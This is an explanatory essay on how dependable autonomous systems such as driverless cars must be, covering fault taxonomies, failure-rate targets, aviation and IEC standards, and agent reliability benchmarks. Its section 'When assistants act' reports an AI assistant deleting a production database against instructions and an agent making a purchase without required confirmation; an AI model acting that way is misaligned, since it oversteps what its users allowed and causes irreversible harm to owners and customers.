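# Dependability requirements for autonomous systems that replace human operators

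## What is an autonomous system, and what does dependability mean?

An autonomous system is a machine, or a group of machines, that perceives its surroundings, chooses among goals and acts on them without a human operator. Driverless taxis are the most familiar example, and engineers are also working on autonomous power grids and factories. These systems take over work that people used to do, in which a mistake can injure or kill someone. A system is dependable if its failures are rare and mild enough to tolerate, and there are good reasons to believe they will stay that way.

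### Automation and autonomy

Many machines run without an operator but are not autonomous. A thermostat, for example, turns the heater on when the room cools to a set minimum and off when the room warms to a set maximum. Its environment is a room and a heater, its input is a number that needs no interpretation, and its designer fixed every response in advance.

In *Autonomous Systems*, the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis (2018) compared the thermostat with four more demanding machines. An automatic train shuttle also works from numbers, mainly position and speed. A fixed controller usually keeps it safe, while further commands adapt the service to the load. A chess robot must read the position from a camera image, and it selects among strategies during play because no designer can store an answer for every position. A football robot must do the same in real time while the ball and the players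 move. A driverless car must also deal with other road users, whose number changes without warning, and with traffic rules that are much harder to formalise than those of chess.

*Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2022) distinguishes autonomous systems from simpler automated ones by five functions. Perception recognises things, such as a pedestrian or a traffic light, in images and signals. Reflection builds and updates a model of the machine and its surroundings. Goal management selects a set of predefined goals that fit the situation and don't conflict with each other. Planning computes the commands to pursue those goals. Knowledge management maintains and extends the stored knowledge that the other functions use. Thermostats and lifts need none of these functions because a fixed control policy is enough.

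*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) defines autonomy more broadly, as a range that starts with a simple reaction to a sensor reading, so a thermostat would qualify. Sifakis and Harel also allow for degrees of autonomy, but they insist that small improvements will not close the large gap between automation and full autonomy. Their narrower usage is more helpful for questions of safety, because an engineer can check every response of a thermostat but can't list every scene that a car will meet in a city. Engineers call a setting like the city an open environment.

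### One tenth of a second in a driverless car

The five functions run in a loop. For safe driving, Sifakis and Harel put one cycle at around a tenth of a second, in which a car at 30 miles per hour travels about 1.3 metres. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) illustrates what has to happen in that time with a car approaching a red light while a child is on the crossing and another vehicle is ahead.

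Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) supply raw data. The perception software, usually a neural network, identifies the light, the child and the vehicle, and estimates where they are and how fast they are moving. It also checks the result against stored knowledge, such as whether a traffic light at that spot fits the car's position on the approach to the junction. Reflection adds this information and the car's own speed to the model of the surroundings, then projects what could happen next. A detailed map of the junction helps with this, as does a stored figure for how fast a given type of vehicle can accelerate.

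Goal management then has to reconcile negative goals, such as avoiding a collision, with positive ones, such as reaching the destination, saving fuel and keeping the passenger comfortable. For the moment, stopping before the line takes priority over completing the trip. Planning computes a sequence of braking and steering commands. In Sifakis's scheme, the car carries out only the first command before the loop starts again with fresh data, because the child may have turned back and a plan made a tenth of a second ago may no longer fit. A long journey takes hundreds of thousands of these cycles.

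Sifakis's 2026 design adds a second loop that monitors the machine itself. If the battery falls below 15 percent, this loop generates candidate goals, such as recharging at one of two stations or returning to base. It then selects one and passes it to the driving functions.

Each function depends on the one before it. If the perception software wrongly detects a gap in the traffic, the planning software can work correctly and still plan a manoeuvre that hits a lorry.

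### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), the standard reference, gives two definitions of dependability. The original definition is the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted". The newer one supplies a criterion by requiring a system to avoid failures that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable. Dependability covers several qualities, including safety, reliability and availability. Safety means the absence of catastrophic consequences, reliability means that correct service continues, and availability means that the system is ready when someone needs it. A system can have one of these qualities and lack another. For example, a driverless car that never leaves the depot is safe but provides no transport.

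The same vocabulary distinguishes faults, errors and failures, terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A fault is the cause of an error, typically a defect in a component or a mistake in the design. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces. A failure occurs when the system does not behave as its users require.

Sifakis and Harel mention an autopilot that reportedly mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light, which illustrates the chain from fault to error to failure. The fault was plausibly that the network's training had given it no way to rule out traffic lights in the sky. Such a fault can stay dormant for months. It becomes active when the moon hangs low over the road, and the resulting error is a yellow light in the car's model of its surroundings. The error may have no effect, because the next image corrects it or the car is slowing down anyway.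 The system fails only if the car brakes for the moon on an open motorway.

The chain repeats at every scale, since the failure of a camera is a fault in the car that uses it. A failure can also occur when no part is broken. Sifakis and Harel describe four cars that reach a four-way stop at the same time. Each car follows the right-of-way rule exactly and waits for another, so none of them moves.

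### Three strategies and four states

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a system as being in one of four states: OK, error, safe failure or unsafe failure. Each of the classic strategies for dependability acts on different transitions between these states.

Fault avoidance aims to prevent the system from moving from OK to error, through rigorous design and a thorough understanding of how each part works. Fault tolerance allows for errors and returns the system to OK before they have any effect outside it, for instance by using duplicate hardware to take over from a defective unit. This works only if something can recognise the error, which requires engineers to have clearly defined correct behaviour.

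When tolerance does not succeed, failure management tries to make the failure safe. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a failed train comes to a halt. The passengers lose time, the operator takes the train out of service, and the railway returns to the OK state. If trains collide instead, the failure is unsafe, and the railway needs what engineers call resilience. It recovers at great cost and revises its signalling system so that the accident does not recur.

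Failure management can achieve more with some machines than with others. A train standing on a protected track is in little danger. A car that stops in the fast lane has exchanged one hazard (a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm) for another, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight.

Conventional safety engineering puts fault avoidance first. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that this priority does not suit machine learning, because developers develop a network's behaviour by experiment and cannot inspect its inner workings well enough to show that it has no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore rely mainly on fault tolerance, in which guards check the output of the learned parts and backup controllers can take over. They see a role for resilience where society can accept some failures and learn from them, but not where the harm would be irreversible.

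They also distinguish building a system that seldom fails from assurance, which means justifying the claim that its failures will stay below a stated bound. Developers often merge the two tasks, but a company can greatly improve its software year after year and still have no such justification.

### Counting failures

The natural unit for a bound on failures depends on how the machine works. An aircraft's flight controls operate continuously, so engineers count failures per hour. A nuclear shutdown system is idle until it is needed, so failures per demand is the sensible measure. Road safety statistics usually count deaths per mile.

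Converting between units requires a fact about how people use the machine. Suppose driverless cars caused one death per billion miles, at an average speed of 30 miles per hour. An hour of driving then covers 30 miles, and the rate per hour is

30 × (1 / 1,000,000,000) = 3 × 10⁻⁸,

or one death in about 33 million hours. Bloomfield and Rushby, who make the same conversion, round the result up to about 10⁻⁷. At 60 miles per hour the identical rate per mile would give twice as many deaths per hour, so a comparison between a car and an aircraft depends partly on the speed one assumes. To convert a rate per demand, one needs to know how often demands arise.

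At ten times a second, the system runs the cycle described earlier about 1.2 trillion times in a billion miles at 30 miles per hour. Most wrong cycles do no harm, because the next one corrects them, but only one death is allowed in all 1.2 trillion.

### Where the system may operate, and who does what

A failure rate also means little without the conditions under which it holds. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering society's standard vocabulary for automated driving, defines a system's operational design domain (ODD) as the conditions in which its designers intend it to function. One of its examples is a vehicle designed to operate only inside a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

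The same document defines six levels of driving automation by the division of labour between person and machine. At Level 0 the driver does everything. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both, while the driver watches the road and supervises. From Level 3 upwards the system performs the whole driving task. A Level 3 system may still prompt a person to take over when something goes wrong. A Level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition, such as a stop on the hard shoulder, by itself. Level 5 removes the restriction to a particular ODD.

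SAE International warns against reading its level numbers as marks of quality. The manufacturer assigns the level according to its design intent, and no test can establish it. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, because almost nothing unexpected can reach them. A Level 3 car that drives in mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. SAE International also avoids the word "autonomous", on the grounds that even the most advanced driving systems carry out their users' commands and do not govern themselves.

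### What the operator did besides driving

A United Nations regulation requires automated driving systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). Competent drivers do a good deal besides steering and braking.

Human operators notice faults and respond to them. In one of SAE International's examples, a defective brake caliper makes the car pull slightly to the left. At Level 2, the driver feels the pull and corrects the steering or switches the feature off. At Level 4, the system has to detect the deviation, compensate for it and bring the car to a safe stop. In the terms of the four-state model, the driver was returning the car from error to OK, often without thinking about it, and engineers who remove the driver must design the system to do the same. Older automation also left this work to people. Sifakis pointed out in 2018 that programmable controllers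 run a production line while qualified staff supervise and coordinate it.

Drivers also improvise. Sifakis and Harel wrote in 2022 that people manage rare events better than machines because they use common sense and are not confined to a predefined set of goals. A driver recognises a stop sign half covered in snow from its size, colour and location. Sifakis and Harel were comparing people with neural networks that had to learn each such case from examples, so the comparison does not settle what newer systems can do. But operators of driverless vehicles still plan for rare events by having people help remotely. SAE International describes a Level 4 vehicle that stops for an object that appears too large to drive over. A remote assistant sees through the vehicle's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the system to proceed.

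Finally, the operator is responsible for the result. A driver who causes a death may lose a licence or go to prison, and knows this while driving. Developers can give a machine a negative score or disconnect it, but Sifakis argues in his 2026 paper that neither is a punishment in the human sense, so responsibility has to remain with the people and organisations that build and run the machine. For driverless fleets, SAE International assigns part of the operator's role to fleet operations, where someone has to deal with the police when they stop an empty car.

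## Why does an error cost more here than in a game program or an assistant?

A Go program can lose a game, and a chat assistant can get a date wrong, without harming anyone. Errors are less acceptable in systems that replace human operators. Sifakis and Harel call these systems "very different from game-playing robots or intelligent personal assistants". In *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks*, Sifakis, Li and colleagues (2025) strengthened the wording to "fundamentally different".

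Both papers give two reasons. Autonomous systems are often critical, meaning that their failures can do serious damage. They also have to pursue changing and sometimes conflicting goals in surroundings that nobody can fully predict. The first reason concerns how harmful an error is, and the second concerns how hard errors are to avoid. A machine whose errors would be very harmful may still work in conditions that make them easy to avoid, and vice versa.

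### Four machines compared

The table compares a program that plays Go, a chat assistant, a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs software on its own) and a driverless car.

| | Go program | Chat assistant | Coding agent | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical serious harm | A lost game | Bad advice that someone follows | Lost data or money | Death |
| Surroundings | A closed board | Anything a user types | Every system it can reach | The open road |
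| Deadline | The game clock | The user's patience | Usually flexible | A fraction of a second |
| Goals | Winning | The request, within the developer's rules | The task, without side effects | Safety, traffic law, progress and comfort |
| Who bears the harm | The player | Mostly the user | The owner and the owner's customers | Passengers and strangers |
| Check before the output takes effect | Unnecessary | The reader | Often a reviewer | None |
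| Retry | A new game | A new question | Possible if a backup exists | Possible until impact |

Engineers usually define risk as the severity of a harm multiplied by its frequency. A program whose worst mistake is losing a game can make that mistake often and still be worth using. Nobody can make a death less severe, so developers of self-driving cars have to make fatal errors rare. How serious a coding agent's mistakes can be depends on what it has access to. Deleting a file does no lasting damage if there is a backup, but making a payment or publishing a password may be impossible to undo.

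The openness of its environment distinguishes a self-driving car from a game program, but not from an assistant. A Go program sees all 361 points on the board and plays by rules that never change, while streets and chat conversations have no such limits. Sifakis and colleagues therefore classify systems by how they interact with their surroundings. They class ChatGPT as a transformer, which turns an input into an output, and a self-driving autopilot as a controller, which acts on its surroundings in a continuous loop and has to deal with the results. By that definition, a coding agent is also a controller, since each command it runs can change the files it reads next.

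Deadlines are much tighter in traffic, where a correct decision that arrives late can be as dangerous as a wrong one. Tournament rules set the time limits in Go, but how quickly a car must respond depends on the movement of other road users. A chat assistant that takes ten seconds longer than usual annoys its user, while a car at 30 miles per hour travels 134 metres in that time.

A self-driving car has to reconcile competing goals, whereas a Go program's sub-goals all serve the aim of winning. Sifakis and Harel consider manoeuvres such as overtaking the hardest part, because the car must stay safe and controllable while it cannot predict what others will do. Any goal it adopts halfway through must also be compatible with those it is still pursuing. If an ambulance comes up behind a car that is halfway past a lorry, the car has to make way, but it would hit the lorry if it moved back into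 its lane. An assistant also meets conflicts, for instance when a request breaks its developer's rules, but it can ask a question or decline.

An autonomous system's errors can also harm people who never agreed to take part, such as pedestrians, whereas a Go program's opponent chose to play. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) states that a software flaw in an autonomous system is "no longer just a bug" and may violate law and morality. Assistants can harm outsiders too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a New York City government chatbot that gave illegal business advice. An owner who followed such advice could have wronged employees who had never used the chatbot.

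People tolerate errors in assistants largely because a human reviews the work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants despite their mistakes because a person approves the code before it takes effect. They add that a 90 percent success rate can be good enough for an agent that assists a person, but not for one that works alone if nobody can predict which tasks it will fail. A passenger in a self-driving car cannot provide this kind of review when the car makes ten driving decisions a second.

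The car does have more chances to correct itself than the other three machines, because it observes the road again in every cycle until impact. These chances greatly affect how accurate each cycle has to be.

### How accurate does each cycle have to be?

At ten cycles a second, a car completes 36,000 cycles an hour. Suppose its developers aim for no more than 3 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, the rate calculated earlier for one death per billion miles. If every wrong cycle killed someone, the permitted error rate per cycle would be

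(3 × 10⁻⁸) / 36,000 ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹³.

A neural network that misread one image in a million would exceed this limit more than a million times over.

Real systems do not need to come near that figure, because most errors in a single cycle are harmless. The road may be empty, or the next cycle may correct the mistake. Suppose a mistake is fatal only if it lasts for a full second, or ten cycles in a row, and that errors in successive cycles are independent. If p is the error rate per cycle, the chance of ten errors in a row is p¹⁰. Setting p¹⁰ equal to 8 × 10⁻¹³ gives a p of about 0.06, so on these assumptions the car could misread its surroundings in about 6 percent of cycles and still meet the target.

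However, errors in successive images are unlikely to be independent. The same network processes nearly the same scene from nearly the same angle each time, so whatever caused one error will probably cause another. If every error lasted at least a second, the limit on new errors would again be 8 × 10⁻¹³ per cycle.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona hit and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across its path. According to the timeline that Bloomfield and Rushby reproduce from the accident investigation, the radar software classified her as a vehicle 5.6 seconds before impact. The lidar software then classified her as "other", then as a vehicle, and alternated between the two for about a second before switching to bicycle, to unknown and, 1.2 seconds before impact, back to bicycle. Because the label kept changing, the tracking software never established where she was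 heading. At ten cycles a second, the system would have had 56 opportunities to correct the error in those 5.6 seconds. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the car combined its sensor data particularly poorly and that developers now use better methods, although nobody yet knows how to provide assurance for them.

Average accuracy does not capture this difference between brief and lasting errors. Two cars could both have perception that is correct in 99.99 percent of cycles. One makes three or four isolated mistakes an hour, each lasting a tenth of a second. The other works perfectly for about 28 hours and then misreads the road for ten seconds. Their averages are identical, but only the second car regularly travels more than 100 metres while misreading the road. An average also gives the same weight to misreading a litter bin as to misreading a child.

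### Success rates of 50 and 80 percent

Researchers commonly report the abilities of AI agents at success rates that would be useless for a car. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a prominent example from the research organisation METR, tracks how well agents handle software tasks. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

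GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Its 80 percent horizon was only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. METR obtains such figures by fitting a logistic curve to an agent's results. Extrapolating from a curve of this kind through the two points for GPT-5, with task length on a logarithmic scale, gives a 99 percent horizon of roughly half a minute. METR publishes no 99 percent horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

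Newer models do far better. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR put the 50 percent horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. She explains that the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had too few long tasks. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

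METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow similarly, so the tasks that agents almost always complete should be getting longer too. But even a 99 percent success rate is low for an operator. A taxi that made 20 trips a day and completed 99 percent of them safely would have about one unsafe trip every five days. A software agent with the same success rate could be extremely valuable if someone notices the failed tasks and reruns them.

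### The same task, five times

A success rate of 50 percent could describe an agent that always solves the same half of its tasks, or one that has an even chance on each. METR found a mixture of the two when it tested GPT-5 on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Operators can keep a machine away from tasks that it always fails, much as an operational design domain keeps a car off unsuitable roads, but random failures are harder to avoid.

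Rabanser and colleagues measured this property separately from average success. They ran each task five times and calculated the share of successful runs, p. The consistency score for the task is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth has the same average success rate as an agent with a 90 percent chance on every task. The first agent's average consistency score is 1, while the second's, over many runs of each task, approaches (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64.

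*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) includes a stricter measure, which counts a task as solved only if every repeated trial succeeds. With five trials, the repeatable agent still solves 90 percent of tasks, while the erratic agent solves 59 percent (0.9⁵).

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA consists of 165 assistant tasks that involve web browsing and files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where an agent can change bookings and issue refunds, and they used 26 of its tasks whose answer keys others had verified. They also reworded the instructions and deliberately made some of the agents' tools fail.

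The agents' reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while their accuracy rose much faster. Reliability combined consistency, robustness and the quality of the agents' confidence estimates. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Most models handled tool failures well, but some did worse when the same instruction was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a task and does not always use the same one.

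Recent models did estimate their own chances of success more accurately and break fewer of the researchers' rules. The study has clear limits, since it used two benchmarks with only one software set-up each, and developers have since released stronger models than the newest ones it tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It is good evidence that accuracy and consistency can improve at different speeds, but weaker evidence of how consistent agents are at the end of 2026.

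Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 percent would still have a good average. Their separate safety score multiplies the probability of a violation by its average severity and subtracts the result from 1. A severe violation counts as 1 and a minor one as 0.25, so an agent that commits severe violations in 1 percent of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits minor violations in 4 percent. This scale may suit customer service, where a wrong refund is a typical violation, but it would be far too narrow for a car, because it treats a severe outcome as only four times as bad as a minor one. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* describes the harms of agents as heavy-tailed, meaning that most failures are benign but a few are catastrophic. If so, the average severity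 is a poor guide to the worst cases.

### When assistants act

The main objection to Sifakis and Harel's distinction is that products called assistants now take actions as well as talk, sometimes without their users' approval. Rabanser and colleagues cite two cases from 2025. In one, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database, the live data on which a service runs, despite instructions not to. In the other, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, made a purchase without getting the required confirmation.

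On this view, a system's criticality depends on its use, not its technology. The same language model can draft a birthday message or administer a hospital's database. Similarly, Topcu and colleagues consider assurance valid only for the context in which it was established.

Sifakis and colleagues' own classification supports the objection. They group systems by how they interact with their surroundings and by whether mathematics can define their correct behaviour. Flight controllers share a category with thermostats because engineers can work out both systems' responses in advance. Chess programs belong to a more demanding category because no designer can work out a response to every position in advance. Yet a faulty flight controller can kill hundreds of people, while a faulty chess program kills nobody. Football robots and self-driving autopilots also share a category, although a football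 robot's mistake only loses a goal. Technical difficulty is evidently a poor guide to how much harm an error can do.

Elsewhere, Sifakis and colleagues do consider how AI is used. They find it conceivable to use AI in conversation with people in the loop, but "unthinkable" to integrate it into autonomous industrial systems, which need a level of trust that matches their criticality. "Unthinkable" is too strong as a description of practice, because companies already give agents direct control over software and money. It is easier to defend as a warning about unguarded use, and the Replit case is an example of what can go wrong.

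The objection is largely right: "assistant" and "autonomous system" are unreliable labels for deciding how much dependability a product needs. The rows of the table are a better guide because we can apply them to each deployment. A coding agent that works on a copy of the data, with a reviewer who approves the result, is close to the Go program. If its owner gives it the password to the live database and removes the reviewer, it becomes more like the car, although it still has more time to act than the car does.

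Software's owners can often undo errors or limit their effects. They can restore a backup, restrict an agent's permissions or delay a payment until someone approves it. A car's developers can limit its speed and routes, but they cannot try a manoeuvre on a copy of the street and get the result approved before the car performs it on the real one.

### The replacement game

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Sifakis and Harel find this kind of test insufficient for machines that take over human work, so they also propose a "replacement game". In this game, a machine takes a person's place in a large organisation, with all its other members and its complete surroundings. The machine passes if a human tester cannot detect the replacement.

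A system that replaces a human operator faces a much harder test, because it has to act on time and work with others as well as produce plausible text. A robotaxi can fail this test without hitting anything. Bloomfield and Rushby mention dozens of incidents, reported by the City of San Francisco, in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency responders. A competent driver would usually have known to move.

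A recent experiment at the research institute Epoch AI resembles a small part of the game. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how six models performed on tasks from the institute's own work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities. High benchmark scores evidently did not enable these models to replace Epoch's staff, though the experiment covered office work at a single organisation and did not test driving.

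One weakness of the replacement game as a test of dependability is that it rewards resemblance to people, including their faults. A car that never sped and never drove like someone who was tired or looking at a phone might be identified as a machine because it drove too well.

The game also depends on what a tester can observe. Bloomfield and Rushby put the fatal accident rate on American roads at a little over 10 per billion miles, or about one per 100 million. A tester who rode 10,000 miles a year with an average driver would wait around 10,000 years for a fatal accident. If a machine were ten times as dangerous, the wait would still be about 1,000 years, so the tester would almost certainly notice no difference.

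## How rarely may a system that replaces a human operator fail?

Passengers could not tell a safe driverless car from one ten times as dangerous by riding in it, so regulators and engineers have to set an acceptable failure rate in advance. Aviation authorities set a numerical limit. Road authorities mostly compare the machine with a human driver, and people disagree about which driver should be the standard. Medical regulators have to set two limits, because a diagnostic system can miss a disease or report one that isn't there.

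### One failure in a billion hours

The aviation limit applies to failure conditions, which are dangerous states of the aircraft caused by one or more failures, such as the loss of all braking. *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance that the US Federal Aviation Administration revised in 2024, defines a failure condition as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Designers must make every catastrophic condition "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to occur during the operating life of all aircraft of that type.

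Bloomfield and Rushby turn this phrase into a number. All the aircraft of a modern type together make between 10⁸ and 10⁹ flights, which last about 90 minutes on average. At the upper end, the type flies for 1.5 × 10⁹ hours, and a condition that should occur less than once in that time needs a rate below

1 / (1.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

which engineers round to 10⁻⁹. The rounding has some effect. At exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour, a type that made a billion flights would on average suffer the condition 1.5 times, and the chance of avoiding it altogether would be only 22 percent (e⁻¹·⁵). For a type that made 100 million flights, the chance would be 86 percent.

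The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition comes from British regulators who were certifying Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of these accidents to the aircraft's systems, which gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. Adding up the probabilities of every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each one a hundredth of the total.

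The limit therefore applies to each condition separately. An aircraft type with 100 conditions exactly at the limit would have a catastrophic failure every ten million flight hours on average, or about 150 if the type flew 1.5 billion hours in its life. The FAA states that its figures are not goals for the accident rate. It has kept them because aircraft designed under these rules have proved acceptably safe in service, but it doesn't rely on the figures alone. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable, and a design whose calculated probability meets the limit is still unacceptable if experience indicates that the condition can occur.

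Europe's aviation safety agency plans to apply the same limit, 10⁻⁹ per hour, to electric air taxis that carry passengers over crowded areas, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness.

### Numerical targets and levels of rigour

The FAA allows less serious conditions to occur more often. The table lists the FAA's limits beside the levels of DO-178C, the aviation industry's software standard.

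| Worst effect of the failure | Limit per flight hour (order of magnitude) | DO-178C level |
|---|---|---|
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D |
| Major: much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic: several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |

The limits in the table are numerical targets, which engineers check by combining the failure rates of individual parts, whereas the DO-178C levels prescribe only how rigorously a team must work. At Level C, for example, the team's tests have to execute every statement in the program. At Level A, they also have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that aviation's software guidelines deliberately avoid failure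 probabilities. A flight computer's software can therefore satisfy Level A without anyone calculating that it fails less than once in a billion hours.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, assigns numbers to its four safety integrity levels (SILs), with one scale for functions needed at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for functions in frequent or continuous use.

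| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The scales differ by a factor of 10,000, roughly the number of hours in a year. Engineers use data on random hardware failures to calculate whether a design meets its band. For software faults, IEC 61508 instead recommends development techniques, with stricter ones at higher levels, so this part of the standard works much like DO-178C. Bloomfield and Rushby associate the lower levels of both standards with failure rates between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁶, but they call such allocations speculative.

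*Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems* (Jenihhin, Sonza Reorda and colleagues, 2019) describes IEC 61508 as the template for many other standards, including IEC 62279 for railways and ISO 26262 for cars. ISO 26262 grades a hazard by its severity, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily the people involved can control it. A defect that pulls a car slightly to the left gets a lower grade if a driver can steer against it, so the same defect may need a higher grade in a car without a driver.

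Software is difficult to fit into a numerical scheme because it doesn't wear out. Given the same input, a fixed program produces the same output every time, whether right or wrong. Pai shows that a failure probability still makes sense if the chance comes from the inputs:

probability of failure = sum of P(x) over all inputs x that the program gets wrong,

where P(x) is how often the input x occurs in use. A network that always misreads traffic lights half hidden by leaves would have one failure rate in a desert town and a higher one in a leafy suburb, although nothing about the network had changed. A numerical target for learned software is therefore meaningful only together with an operational profile, the frequencies with which different situations occur in real use.

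Pai expects aviation regulators to require such targets for learned components, and works through an example. A taxiing aircraft uses a camera and a neural network to detect no-entry signs and alert the crew. A missed alert counts as minor because the pilots are also looking out of the window, so the limit is 10⁻³ per flight hour. The safety analysis allows the network to cause up to 4 × 10⁻⁴ of these failures per flight. An average flight passes two signs, so Pai halves this figure, which means the network may miss at most one sign in 5,000.

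The camera supplies 12 images of each sign. Suppose that the software confirms a sign when the network detects it in at least six of them, and that errors in different images are independent. The network could miss the sign in about 12 percent of individual images and still meet the target. If the limit were a million times lower, as it is for catastrophic conditions, the network could still miss the sign in 1.6 percent of images. These generous allowances, like the earlier figure of 6 percent for a car's cycles, hold only if the errors are independent.

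### Targets for cars

For a car, the starting point is the fatality rate of human drivers. The American rate is about 10 deaths per billion miles, which at 30 miles per hour is 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one death in about 3.3 million hours of driving. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a target ten times better, one death per billion miles, reasonable at first sight.

The table shows what different degrees of improvement would mean if machines did all the driving in the United States, where about 40,000 people a year die on the roads.

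| Compared with the average driver | Deaths per billion miles | Deaths per hour at 30 mph | US deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 40,000 |
| 10 percent fewer deaths | 9 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 36,000 |
| 5 times safer | 2 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 8,000 |
| 10 times safer | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 4,000 |
| 100 times safer | 0.1 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 400 |
| 1,000 times safer | 0.01 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 40 |

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the public would accept a tenfold improvement over human drivers. They quote Herbert Diess, a former chief executive of Volkswagen, as saying that "a ratio of ten-to-one is nowhere near good enough". Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year, and Diess thought that even 320 deaths due to driverless cars would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the target could plausibly be 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers, which would match or exceed the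 requirements for airliners. However, a single executive's prediction is weak evidence for a factor of 1,000.

The airliner limit of 10⁻⁹ applies to one failure condition, while the figures for cars cover deaths from every cause, so comparing them also needs care. The British regulators' original limit for all of an aircraft's systems combined was 10⁻⁷ severe accidents per hour. A car that caused one death per billion miles, or 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, would have fatal accidents less often than that, although an airliner accident can kill hundreds of people at once. If engineers divided the car's rate among 100 failure conditions, as the British did for Concorde, each condition's limit would be 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is stricter than the airliner limit.

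### Which human driver?

"As safe as a human" is an ambiguous standard, because people's risk of a fatal crash varies greatly with where and how they drive. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, cite one death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in the United Kingdom. A car that matched the American average would be about two and a half times as deadly per mile as British traffic. Within Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest. Vehicle age also affects the comparison, since a new driverless car has safety equipment that an average 12-year-old car lacks.

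In their joint 2022 report, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission considered three safety standards for automated vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and safer than the average driver. Everyone they consulted wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but respondents disagreed about the standards, and some thought all three were too low.

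The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles with the aims that authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain should be safer with these vehicles than without them. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published on 17 June and closed on 9 September, proposes setting the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers. It contains ten draft principles, which mostly describe behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and interacting safely with emergency services. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, reports that the final statement will go before Parliament in 2027, so the wording could still change.

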